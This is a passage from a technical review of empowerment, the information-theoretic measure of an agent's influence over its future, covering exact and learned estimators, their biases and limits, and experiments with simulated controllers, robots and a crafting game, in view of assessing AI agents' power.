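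The value at the start depends on the agent not knowing which side the cheese is on. The side is already fixed in any particular run, and an observer who knew it would calculate 1.585 bits before the agent had moved. The agent also has 1.585 bits over the final observation from the start if it is allowed two steps and can react after the first. It can then read the cue and choose whether to finish with cheese, with a shock or at the cue. If it had to choose both actions in advance, it would have only 1 bit.

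The increase also depends on how the maze encodes observations. In the standard version, an observation combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. *Active Inference* reports that with this encoding, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) specifies four actions, one for each position, and observations that always reveal where the agent is. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits both before and after the agent sees the cue.

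*Active Inference* suggests using only the readings that the agent has preferences about, which in this maze means the reward. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of the maze, the arms give the expected result 98% of the time, so the value after the cue is slightly lower than in the simplified maze.

| One-step empowerment | Start | Trap | After the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified maze | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |
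| Standard maze, all readings | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Standard maze, reward only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1.49 bits |

Exploring thus raises empowerment for some outcome variables and leaves it unchanged for others. Using only the reward as the outcome restores the effect, but it makes the measure depend on what the agent wants, which empowerment was meant to avoid. It would also be hard for a language model, because nobody has a list of its preferences.

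### Why a competent agent can score zero

In the simplified maze, an agent that always prefers cheese will visit the cue and then go to the cheese every time. *Active Inference* remarks that its actual empowerment is therefore always zero, although its potential empowerment is 1 bit at the start and 1.585 bits after the cue. Its effective empowerment is also zero.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so it is zero when the action is certain. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the same limit to decide what an assistant should write for a person. If the next piece of text is predictable, the person gains little effective empowerment by writing it, so the assistant can write it for them.

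Effective empowerment can be a seriously misleading score for competent agents. Suppose one trading agent always makes the best trade, while another picks uniformly at random from eight trades. If the outcome variable records which trade went through, the first agent has zero effective empowerment and the second has 3 bits, even though both have the same access and the first uses it much better. Effective empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment in the same state, but the bound may be almost uninformative for a skilled agent with a settled goal.

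An assessor who measures effective empowerment also has to fix the mix of tasks, because a competent agent can score higher if its goals vary. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that when an agent pursues every goal deterministically, all the directed information from its actions comes from differences between its goals. With N equally likely goals, the total is at most log₂ N bits. Song and colleagues give their agents many tasks and leave the task out of the calculation, so a change of task appears as variation in the agent's actions. A perfectly predictable agent would score zero on a single task but could score up to 3 bits on eight equally common tasks that each have a different result.

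## How is empowerment computed when the environment can be modelled?

Once an assessor has chosen the actions, the outcome variable and the horizon, they need a model that gives the probability of each outcome after each sequence of actions to calculate empowerment. In a deterministic world, they then only need to count the distinct outcomes that the sequences can produce. When outcomes are noisy and the set of actions is finite, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto developed independently in 1972.

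### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm gives each sequence of actions a weight, which is the probability of choosing it. It starts with equal weights and then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall under the current weights, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
2. For each action sequence, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own outcomes and the overall outcomes, D(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [p(s|a)/p(s)].
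3. Multiply each weight by e^D(a).
4. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1 again.

A sequence gains weight if its outcomes are unlike those of most other sequences. The weighted average of the divergences is the mutual information under the current weights, and therefore a lower bound on empowerment. The largest single divergence is an upper bound, and the search can stop when the two bounds are close enough. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

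*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the actions are weighted equally, the first state has probability 0.99 and the second 0.01. The divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, for each of the 99 actions and ln 100, or about 4.6, for the last. The weighted average is only 0.056 nats, which makes the agent appear to have almost no influence.

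The first update multiplies the weight of each common action by 1/0.99 and the weight of the odd action by 100. The 99 common actions then have a total weight of 1, as does the odd action, so after normalising, the odd action has half the weight. The two states are now equally likely, and the mutual information is ln 2 nats (about 0.69), or 1 bit. Another update would change nothing, because every divergence is now ln 2.

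One update is always enough when each action has only one possible outcome, but noisy outcomes usually require more. Jung and colleagues also calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells, where moves did not go as intended up to one time in five. The values they plotted ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi outcomes that it could not produce elsewhere.

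Weighting all action sequences equally is simpler, but the error can grow with the horizon. Jung and colleagues show this in a world of three states, one of which is a trap. From one of the other states, the agent's two actions lead to different states. With equal weights, its influence over one step is equivalent to 2 distinguishable outcomes, but over five steps it falls to 1.14, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. The maximum over all possible weights stays at 2 for every horizon. Equal weights would probably also understate the influence of an AI agent at a command line, where most random sequences of commands produce only error messages.

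### Why long horizons are expensive

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly 9.8 million ten-step ones. In Jung and colleagues' version, each update compares every sequence with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. An AI agent that makes ten calls, each to one of 40 tools, has about 10¹⁶ possible sequences even if the tools have no settings.

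Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, ran into this limit with a simulated agent that had to find food in two opposite corners of a grid of only 25 cells. They ran a separate calculation for each of more than 90,000 combinations of position, energy level and belief about the food. They used a horizon of five steps and ruled out ten because it would have taken too much computation. Since the corners are eight moves apart, an agent at one food source could not take the other into account, and it stayed close to the source it had reached. Its lack of exploration was therefore at least partly a result of the limit on computation.

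One way to cover more time with the same number of action sequences is to make each action last longer. In some of their tests, Jung and colleagues held each action constant for four simulation steps, which leaves out any sequence that changes action sooner. They also mention work by Tom Anthony and colleagues, who pruned the sequences in discrete worlds and extended the horizon more than tenfold with a similar amount of computation.

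### Continuous states

A pendulum's angle can take any value, so its possible outcomes can't be listed and added up. Dividing the range into bins produces a finite list, but it can also create differences that do not exist. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can move to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers, so it seems to have a choice of outcomes. From 1.0 it can move to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it seems to have no choice, even though the line is the same in both places.

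Jung and colleagues avoided bins by adding random noise to the outcome of each sequence, so that outcomes close together overlap and count as partly the same. To estimate the divergence for a sequence, they drew 200 random outcomes from the model and averaged ln [p(s|a)/p(s)] over them. With too little noise, every sequence seems to have its own outcome, and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere. With too much, all outcomes blur together and empowerment is close to zero. They chose the amount of noise for each task by trial and error.

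Jung and colleagues also let the agent learn its own model. It recorded what happened after each action and fitted Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a quantity and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. To look several steps ahead, it used the average prediction for one step as the starting point for the next. This ignores the uncertainty in the earlier predictions, so it makes outcomes look more certain than they are and probably overestimates empowerment. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible for horizons of three to five steps.

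Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replaced the random samples with a formula. When Gaussian distributions describe both the outcomes of an action and the outcomes overall, the formula gives the divergence between them directly. Their method also works for continuous actions, such as applying any force within a motor's range. In a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright and at rest.

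### The pendulum, the bicycle and the acrobot

Jung and colleagues tested their method on three simulated machines. Like Klyubin and colleagues' pole controller, the agent always moved to the state with the highest empowerment.

In the pendulum task, the motor was too weak to lift the pole in one movement. The agent swung the pole back and forth until it had enough energy, then balanced it upright for the rest of the 20-second run. It behaved almost like a controller optimised for that goal.

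In the bicycle task, the agent kept a moving bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. Many of its failures were unavoidable because the bicycle was already falling too fast. One avoidable failure occurred when the bicycle started upright but was tipping at 20 degrees per second. The agent kept it from falling when it tipped to one side, but not when it tipped to the other. Drawing more random samples fixed this, so the cause was an inaccurate estimate of empowerment.

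The acrobot is a two-part robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and stayed there, but one of the agent's three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

In another experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moved while controlling it. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received a reward for balancing the pole, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states. RMAX then scored higher on that reward, with about 78 against the agent's 56. The speed comparison is not quite fair, because RMAX also had to discover the goal and used a grid instead of Gaussian processes.

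### The linear-Gaussian method

There is no need to list sequences if small changes in the actions have proportional effects on the outcome. Salge and colleagues describe a method that assumes

S = TA + Z

where A is the list of forces that the agent applies over the horizon, S is the outcome, Z is Gaussian noise and T is a matrix that gives the effect of each force on each part of the outcome. Few real systems are linear like this, so the method first linearises the dynamics. It replaces them with a straight-line approximation that is accurate close to one particular path, usually the path that the system would follow if the agent did nothing.

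A single push on a pendulum changes both its angle and its speed, so the entries of T mix different kinds of influence together. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, separates them into independent directions. Each direction has a gain g, which is the change in the outcome for each unit of action. If the agent's actions in that direction have power P, meaning variance, and the noise has variance N, the direction carries

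½ log₂(1 + g²P/N) bits

This is the formula for the vibrating slider with a gain added. Empowerment is its sum over all the directions. Salge and colleagues print the formula with g instead of g², so anyone who reuses it with gains needs to square the gains first.

The assessor sets a total power budget, which keeps empowerment finite, and divides it among the directions by "water-filling". The budget is like water poured into a tank with an uneven floor, where each direction is a section with its floor at height N/g². The water fills the deepest section first and reaches another section only when its level rises above that section's floor.

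Suppose there are two directions with gains of 2 and 0.5, and that the noise variance and the power budget are both 1. The floors are at 1/2² = 0.25 and 1/0.5² = 4. One unit of water raises the level in the first section to 1.25, which is far below 4, so the first direction gets all the power. Empowerment is therefore

½ log₂(1 + 2² × 1) = ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits

Dividing the power equally would give only 0.88 bits. The second direction receives nothing until the budget exceeds 3.75.

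The result depends on the noise and power that the assessor assumes. For the same machine, assuming either a quarter of the noise or four times the power would give 2.04 bits. These assumptions can also change which of two states has more empowerment. The table compares the state above with one in which both gains are 1.5, keeping the noise variance at 1.

| Power budget | Gains of 2 and 0.5 | Gains of 1.5 and 1.5 |
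|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 4 | 2.04 bits | 2.46 bits |
| 10 | 2.83 bits | 3.61 bits |

The largest gain matters most when power is scarce, but a second strong direction becomes more important as power increases. Salge and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in the pendulum. As they raised the power, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and a controller that maximised empowerment then left the pendulum hanging. They suggest that an agent with a strong motor can stay there because it can reach all the useful positions without careful preparation.

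The method also permits an occasional very large action, because a power budget limits only the average, whereas a real motor has a fixed maximum. A straight-line approximation works badly when new options appear suddenly, such as when the agent reaches a box and can now push it. This is probably a serious obstacle for AI agents that use tools, because actions such as sending an email and deleting a file don't lie on a continuous scale.

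For physical systems, however, the method is fast. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) divided a horizon of half a second into 500 steps. Even two actions per step would give 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences, too many to list. The controller brought a pendulum upright in about 13 seconds, using a motor limited to 1 newton-metre. It also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum driven only at its middle joint.

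Their analysis helps to explain why empowerment so often favours the upright position. The gains measure how strongly the system amplifies a small push. A slight push decides which way an upright pendulum will fall, but has little lasting effect on one that is hanging down. The pendulum amplifies random disturbances at the motor as much as the agent's own pushes, so if those disturbances were the only noise, amplification would give the agent no advantage. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore also assume a fixed amount of noise in the final reading.

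When the equations of motion are unknown, a neural network can learn the matrix T from recorded actions and their results. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) did this for several simulated systems. Other networks first mapped the observations and actions to coordinates in which the relationship between actions and results was roughly linear. The resulting controller swung up and balanced a pendulum using only pairs of consecutive images as input. The method also kept a one-legged hopping robot standing, with a horizon of 64 steps.

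In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a goal and added a bonus for empowerment. The agent could take a short, narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wide one. As the bonus grew, the agent came to prefer the wide tunnel, where it was less likely to hit the walls.

This approach is more useful for comparing states within one system than for measuring empowerment in bits. Training determines the scale of the new coordinates while the assumed noise stays the same, so the number of bits can depend on the training run. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare the shapes of empowerment maps after rescaling them.

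### Using one distribution to measure and act

The controllers described so far use one distribution of actions to measure empowerment and a separate rule to decide what to do. In the usual linear-Gaussian version, the controller calculates how much hypothetical random actions, centred on no action, would affect the system. It then chooses a real action that moves the system towards higher empowerment.

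*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, October 2026) combines empowerment with model predictive control, a widely used method in which a controller simulates many possible plans, improves on the good ones, carries out the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again. The combined method centres the distribution of imaginary pushes on each plan instead of on doing nothing. The controller linearises the dynamics along the path the plan would produce, uses water-filling to find the best spread of actions around the plan, and scores the plan by the resulting capacity.

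In a linear system this would make no difference, because the gains are the same along every path, but in a pendulum, a plan that brings the pole upright can increase the gains. The new method also needs only first derivatives of the dynamics, while older controllers usually need second derivatives, which are slow to calculate and can be numerically unstable.

The score now depends on both the state and the plan, so it can be higher than the older method's value for the same state. It is still not effective empowerment, because the agent carries out the plan unchanged and uses the spread of actions around it only to measure its own influence.

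Chung and colleagues tested the controller on pendulums that started hanging down. The task reward was 1 when the pole was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the controller failed every task because its simulated plans almost never reached upright. The table shows the share of time the pole spent upright after an initial swing-up period, averaged over ten runs, for four standard ways of searching for plans. In each cell, the first figure is for empowerment alone and the second is for empowerment combined with the reward.

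| Search method | Single pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% / 95% | 22% / 79% | 0% / 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% / 78% | 81% / 100% | 0% / 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% / 100% | 76% / 99% | 3% / 46% |
| Path integral control | 23% / 93% | 24% / 60% | 0% / 0% |

Adding the reward helped in ten of the twelve cases, and the other two stayed at zero. Empowerment had a weight of only 0.0001 in the combined score, so it probably guided the search mainly until the plans began to reach the reward. Empowerment alone almost never balanced the double pendulum, although Tiomkin and colleagues' controller had balanced one. Success therefore seems to depend heavily on the search method and settings as well as the objective.

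Chung and colleagues also dropped a simulated hopping robot from a height. Without any instruction to get up, the controller recovered from the fall and held the robot in a crouch, while a controller based on the older method failed to stabilise it. The researchers were surprised that crouching gave more control than standing straight, the posture Zhao and colleagues had expected from their own hopping robot.

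The new controller was very sensitive to the horizon, and a longer one did not always improve its behaviour. Chung and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to choose the horizon in general. The controller also had to simulate many plans, often more than a controller with a well-designed goal needs for walking or handling objects. Simulating plans is possible for a pendulum or a hopping robot because the equations of motion are known, but nobody has comparable equations for the websites and people an AI agent deals with.

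## How is empowerment estimated from experience alone?

Without such equations, an assessor can still let an agent act and record what happens. Researchers train neural networks on the recordings and use the networks' performance to estimate how much the actions influenced what came next. Counting the different outcomes instead rarely works, because a screenshot or camera image almost never repeats exactly.

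### Guessing the action from its effect

If an agent's actions make a difference, someone who sees the result should be able to tell which action came before it. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an estimator of empowerment. They trained a predictor that looks at the states before and after an action, s and s′, and gives a probability q(a|s,s′) to each action the agent might have taken. For any starting state,

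I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|s,s′)]

where E is the average over trials and a is the action the agent really took. Whoever sets the distribution of actions can calculate H(A), and the average needs only recorded trials, so nobody has to know the environment's probabilities. David Barber and Felix Agakov had published the inequality in 2003. It holds because no predictor can do better on average than one that gives the true probabilities. The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's.

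If the agent sets the switch of the lamp with the loose wire by tossing a fair coin, and the lamp does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the true value is 0.531 bits. A predictor that gives 90% to the switch position matching the lamp reaches this value. One that gives 70% reaches only 0.363 bits. One that gives 99% reaches only 0.323 bits, because it gives the correct position just 1% whenever the wire fails. A predictor that always gives 50% scores zero, even though the switch usually works.

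This inequality applies to one distribution of actions, while empowerment is the maximum over all of them. Mohamed and Rezende therefore alternated between improving the predictor and shifting probability towards the action sequences it could predict from their results. They also trained another network to output the empowerment estimate directly from an image of the current state. This is convenient, but the inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold, because the network's estimate can be too high or too low.

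They checked the method on simple rooms with at most 400 states, where the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm could compute exact five-step empowerment. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between the estimated and exact values was 1.00, but R², a measure of how closely they agreed, was 0.90. The estimates probably ranked the positions correctly but were somewhat off in bits. That is accurate enough for an agent choosing where to go, but less suitable for an assessor who wants the empowerment value itself.

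A predictor could also work forwards, from the action to the next state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is usually harder. In a grid world where the agent moves up, down, left or right, only one action explains a move between neighbouring cells, but an agent in the middle might go to any of four cells next. A simple model that predicts one position with some spread around it would centre its prediction between those four cells.

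### Skills instead of single actions

Guessing every action in a long sequence is difficult and often pointless, since many sequences lead to the same place. Skill-discovery methods replace the sequence with a single hidden choice, called a skill. At the start of a trial, the computer picks a skill z at random, for example a number from 1 to 50, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. The policy can react to what it observes, but the skill stays fixed for the whole trial. A predictor then estimates the skill from a later state, and training rewards the policy when the estimate is correct. Over time, different skills produce recognisably different results, such as walking to different rooms. Gregor and colleagues used this approach in 2016 experiments with noisy grids.

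The number of skills limits the empowerment estimate. With 50 skills, the estimate can be at most log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, even for an agent that could reach a million states.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) describes empowerment in this form as the largest number of distinguishable behaviours an agent can carry out from a state. It also shows that the learned skills do not depend on how the controls are labelled. If two states differ only in which button does what, each skill uses the button that has the same effect in each state. This is useful for comparing AI agents, whose tools may do the same things under different names.

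According to Ji and colleagues, skill discovery methods maximise effective empowerment, which is the influence of the particular set of skills they have learned. This does not by itself measure empowerment at a given state, which requires the best possible set of skills for that state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) makes this explicit by separating the policy that moves the agent towards states with high empowerment from the skills used to measure a state's empowerment. Estimating a state's empowerment means optimising over all sets of skills, and if training stops at a mediocre set, the estimate will be too low.

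### Picking out the true future

A different kind of estimator turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. It takes an action and the outcome that followed it, and mixes that outcome with K − 1 outcomes drawn at random from other trials. A network gives each of the K candidates a positive score for how well it fits the action. The estimate, known as InfoNCE, is the average over many trials of

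log₂ (score of the true outcome ÷ average score of all K candidates)

If the actions have no influence, the true outcome looks like the others and the estimate is at most zero on average. If they have a lot of influence, a good network scores the true outcome far higher than the rest. Scoring outcomes is easier than modelling every pixel of the future, which is why contrastive methods like this one are popular for images and text.

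The estimate cannot exceed log₂ K, where K is the number of candidates. The average includes the true outcome's score, so it is at least 1/K of that score even if every other score is almost zero. The ratio of the true score to the average therefore cannot exceed K. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10 bits, so an agent with 10 bits of influence and an agent with 30 could both get an estimate close to 10. Raising the limit by one bit takes twice as many candidates.

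InfoNCE's inventors used an approximation to show that it is a lower bound on mutual information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without that approximation. It also compared InfoNCE, whose estimates have a ceiling, with bounds that have none. Those bounds can get closer to a large true value on average, but their estimates vary greatly from one sample to the next.

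Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that InfoNCE falls short even when the true value is below the ceiling. If the true value is D bits, it cannot exceed

D − log₂ (1 + (2ᴰ − 1)/K)

The table gives the highest possible estimate for a perfectly trained network, rounded to two decimal places.

| Candidates | True value 2 bits | True value 10 bits | True value 20 bits |
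|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 1.93 | 5.91 | 6.00 |
| 1,024 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

With 1,024 candidates, the estimate is at most about 9 bits when the true value is 10, and it approaches 10 only when the true value is considerably higher. An estimate near that 10-bit ceiling probably means the test used too few candidates.

Ryu and colleagues propose to fix this by including some rounds in which all the candidates are decoys. The network then has to learn how strongly an outcome fits an action in absolute terms, whereas ordinary InfoNCE only teaches it which candidate fits best. Putting the learned values directly into the definition of mutual information gave the most accurate estimates in their tests. However, this estimate is no longer a lower bound, so an inaccurate network could make it too high.

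### How much influence can a sample prove?

It is natural to hope that a cleverer estimator would avoid these limits. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that none can, as long as it assumes nothing about the data. Suppose a method takes N samples and produces a number that is at or below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, for any N of at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that its answer is no more than

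2 ln N + 5 nats

which is about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits.

The reason is related to the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people will more often than not include two who share a birthday. If N samples contain no repeats, there could be billions of billions of possible outcomes or only a few times N², because either would usually produce such a sample. A method that has to be right in every case can only report the smaller number.

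Text quickly reaches this limit. A 100-character message can carry about 475 bits, and an assessor would need something like 10⁷⁰ samples to certify that much influence without any assumptions.

An assessor who controls the agent's actions can get much better evidence, because they know the distribution of actions. Suppose the assessor has an agent write 1,000 random messages of 100 characters to a log, then reads each one back correctly. H(A) is 475 bits by construction, and the test shows that very little uncertainty about the message remains once someone has seen the log. These 1,000 trials are enough to give strong evidence that the log preserves nearly all of the 475 bits. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved is therefore most serious for someone who has only recordings of an agent and doesn't know how it chose its actions.

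McAllester and Stratos suggest another option, giving up the guarantee that the estimate is a lower bound. They train one model to predict an outcome without the related variable and another to predict it from that variable, then subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low, but in their experiments it estimated large values of mutual information better than the lower bounds did.

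Some empowerment methods use the same kind of subtraction. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one, and a second to predict it from both the current observation and the action. They rewarded the agent when knowing the action improved the prediction. To connect this reward to mutual information, they had to assume, among other things, that both networks were about equally far from ideal. If the network without the action is just trained less well, the agent appears to have influence that it doesn't have.

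In a world of three connected rooms, the agent with this reward took 670,000 steps on average to solve the task, compared with 6.7 million for an agent without it. The researchers counted a failed run as 10 million steps. In another world, where the agent had to fetch a key, the reward made no significant difference. An agent rewarded for finding observations that were hard to compress did best in the three rooms, averaging 330,000 steps.

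Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, also learns models with and without the action, but uses them to choose actions rather than to add a reward during training. The policy proposes several actions, and the agent tends to pick one with more estimated influence. Kobayashi notes that errors in the models might lead the agent to prefer states where its actions make the outcome less certain.

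### Learning from old recordings

Until recently, estimating empowerment required the agent to practise, because a skill-discovery method has to try each skill to see where it leads. That can be slow or dangerous, and it's impossible for an assessor who has only a log of past activity. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) describes the first method that estimates empowerment itself, rather than effective empowerment, from recordings alone. The recordings can come from any policy and don't need labels for what the agent was trying to do.

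The difficulty is that the recordings show where the old policy went, while empowerment depends on where the best set of skills would go. Garg and colleagues solve this with temporal-difference backups, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Like Song and colleagues, they use the state at a random future moment as the outcome, with nearer moments more likely. For a skill z, the probability of finding the agent in state s⁺ at that moment obeys

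p(s⁺|s,a) = (1 − γ)·1[s⁺ = s] + γ·E[p(s⁺|s′)]

The term 1[s⁺ = s] is 1 if s⁺ is the current state and 0 otherwise. With probability 1 − γ the chosen moment is now, so the agent is still in s. Otherwise the agent moves to the next state s′, and the same calculation repeats from s′. They set γ to 0.99, so the chosen moment is on average 99 steps ahead.

A network can learn these probabilities from single recorded steps. Each update takes one step from s to s′ and adjusts the prediction at s to agree with the network's own prediction at s′. The prediction at s′ is for an agent that follows the new skill from there onwards, rather than the old policy. If one recording goes from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, the network can learn that a skill could take the agent from the kitchen to the garden, although no recording contains the whole trip.

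Garg and colleagues train 50 skills to be as distinguishable as possible according to these predictions, then estimate empowerment as the mutual information between the skill and the predicted future. They also add a little random noise to the actions, because without it skills whose paths almost coincide would count as fully distinct. Jung and colleagues added noise to outcomes for the same reason.

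In a simulated maze, the empowerment estimates were highest where corridors met and fell towards the dead ends. In another maze, they fell sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sent the agent to a random exit. For a four-legged robot playing football, they rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when it kicked the ball away and rose again as it caught up. For a robot arm, they rose as the gripper approached a cube but fell while the arm carried it, because the gripper had to stay shut to hold the cube.

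For comparison, Garg and colleagues adapted four earlier approaches to work from recordings:

- A contrastive estimator that used other recorded outcomes as decoys gave a reasonable but noisy map.
- An InfoNCE estimator took its decoys from a network trained to imitate the recorded behaviour, and it failed to produce a useful map. With seven decoys for each true example, it could not exceed 3 bits.
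- An estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which has no ceiling, produced values that were practically unlimited.
- A skill-based estimator with 15 skills gave its maximum of log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits, almost everywhere.

The new method clearly did better, but the comparison is not quite fair. It had 50 skills, so its ceiling was nearly 2 bits higher than that of the other skill-based estimator, and the InfoNCE estimator might have improved with more decoys. Three of the four estimators also measured a different quantity, the influence of a single action under the recorded behaviour. Nobody could calculate the true empowerment in these environments, so the researchers judged the maps by whether they matched intuition, and it is hard to know whether any of the values in bits were correct.

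A second experiment tested whether the estimates could help agents reach distant goals when they received no reward until they arrived. Garg and colleagues added a bonus for actions on paths that pass through a state with high estimated empowerment. The bonus depended on the highest value anywhere along the path, so agents lost nothing by moving on from that state. Agents with the bonus did better than the standard agent in five of the nine combinations of task and recordings, and the bonus made little difference in the other four.

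The most worrying result for an assessor is that changing one setting made the robot appear to have the least influence where it had the most. The method penalises skills for straying too far from the recorded actions, because its predictions are unreliable for actions nobody has tried. In one set of football recordings, the robot nearly always dribbled when it was near the ball. When the researchers made the penalty ten times stronger, the robot learned to dribble there under every skill, so the skills became indistinguishable and the estimate fell sharply. The estimates were good only when the penalty stayed within a range of about a factor of ten. Logs of a well-behaved AI agent could easily have the same problem, because they would record the agent doing the same sensible thing every time it had access to something important.

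### Empowerment in an alchemy game

People can often tell that something will be useful before they try it, because they know things that are not in the recordings. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, using data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover others, up to 720 in total. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no points, so the players were presumably exploring because they enjoyed it.

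Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with others. "Human" can produce 83 elements and "alien" only one. In a deterministic world, empowerment measured as channel capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of such a count. Excluding failed combinations, "human" would have log₂ 83, or about 6.4 bits, and "alien" would have 0 bits.

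Players do not know every combination, so the researchers estimated what a player might expect. Using numerical representations of words from a model trained on Wikipedia, they trained one network to predict whether a combination would work and another to predict what it would make. They used only predictions for combinations that the networks had not seen in training. The resulting empowerment values had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

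The researchers then compared each combination a player chose with a random one that the same player could have chosen. Predicted empowerment had a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had rarely used. Part of the empowerment effect arises because players prefer combinations that work, and failed combinations have no empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for true empowerment was 0.08. With more than four million choices, that is still clearly above zero, but it suggests that the wish for further options had a fairly small influence of its own.

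A follow-up experiment tested whether players relied on what they knew about the world. The researchers paid 97 people to play a simplified version of the game and 98 others to play a version with the same rules but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the normal version. In the scrambled version, where players could not see which choices would lead to more options, it was −0.05, so they no longer favoured empowering combinations.

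### Why most errors make empowerment look too low

An estimate of empowerment can be too low because the agent has explored too little, because the estimate uses the agent's own policy instead of the one that gives the highest value, or because the predictor is weak. For example, an agent has 4 bits of empowerment over a dial with 16 positions that each set a different brightness. If it has tried only eight positions, the best policy based on its experience gives 3 bits. If it uses only four of those, equally often, its effective empowerment is 2 bits. A predictor that can only narrow each setting down to two possibilities then lowers the estimate to 1 bit.

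These errors need different remedies. A better predictor, or more examples of the same behaviour, would recover only the last bit. Training a new policy to make its choices as distinguishable as possible would recover another bit. Neither would reveal the positions under the cover unless something made the agent lift it. The estimator can discourage such exploration, because the predictor is inaccurate in new places where it has no examples, and an agent rewarded for being predictable will tend to stay where it is.

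As Garg and colleagues point out, most earlier estimators measure only effective empowerment, including the one that Song and colleagues built for language-model agents.

Estimates can also be too high, even with methods that researchers describe as lower bounds. One cause is testing a predictor on the data that trained it. Suppose a lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does, and a large network memorises 20 trials. The network can then predict the switch position correctly in all 20, giving an estimate of 1 bit of influence when there is none. Testing it on new trials would reveal the error.

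The Donsker–Varadhan bound subtracts the logarithm of an average that a few extremely rare cases can dominate. A limited sample will usually miss those cases, so the average is too small and the estimate too large. Poole and colleagues point out that estimates calculated this way are neither upper nor lower bounds. Estimates that rely on simulated futures, such as those of Garg and colleagues, can also be too high if the learned model predicts differences between skills that would not appear in reality.

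The guarantee is therefore strongest for the original kind of estimate, with a known distribution of actions and a predictor that the assessor tests on many new trials. A high score is then good evidence that the agent has at least that much influence, but a low score may still only mean that nobody has found the right actions yet.

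## What has empowerment shown about language-model agents?

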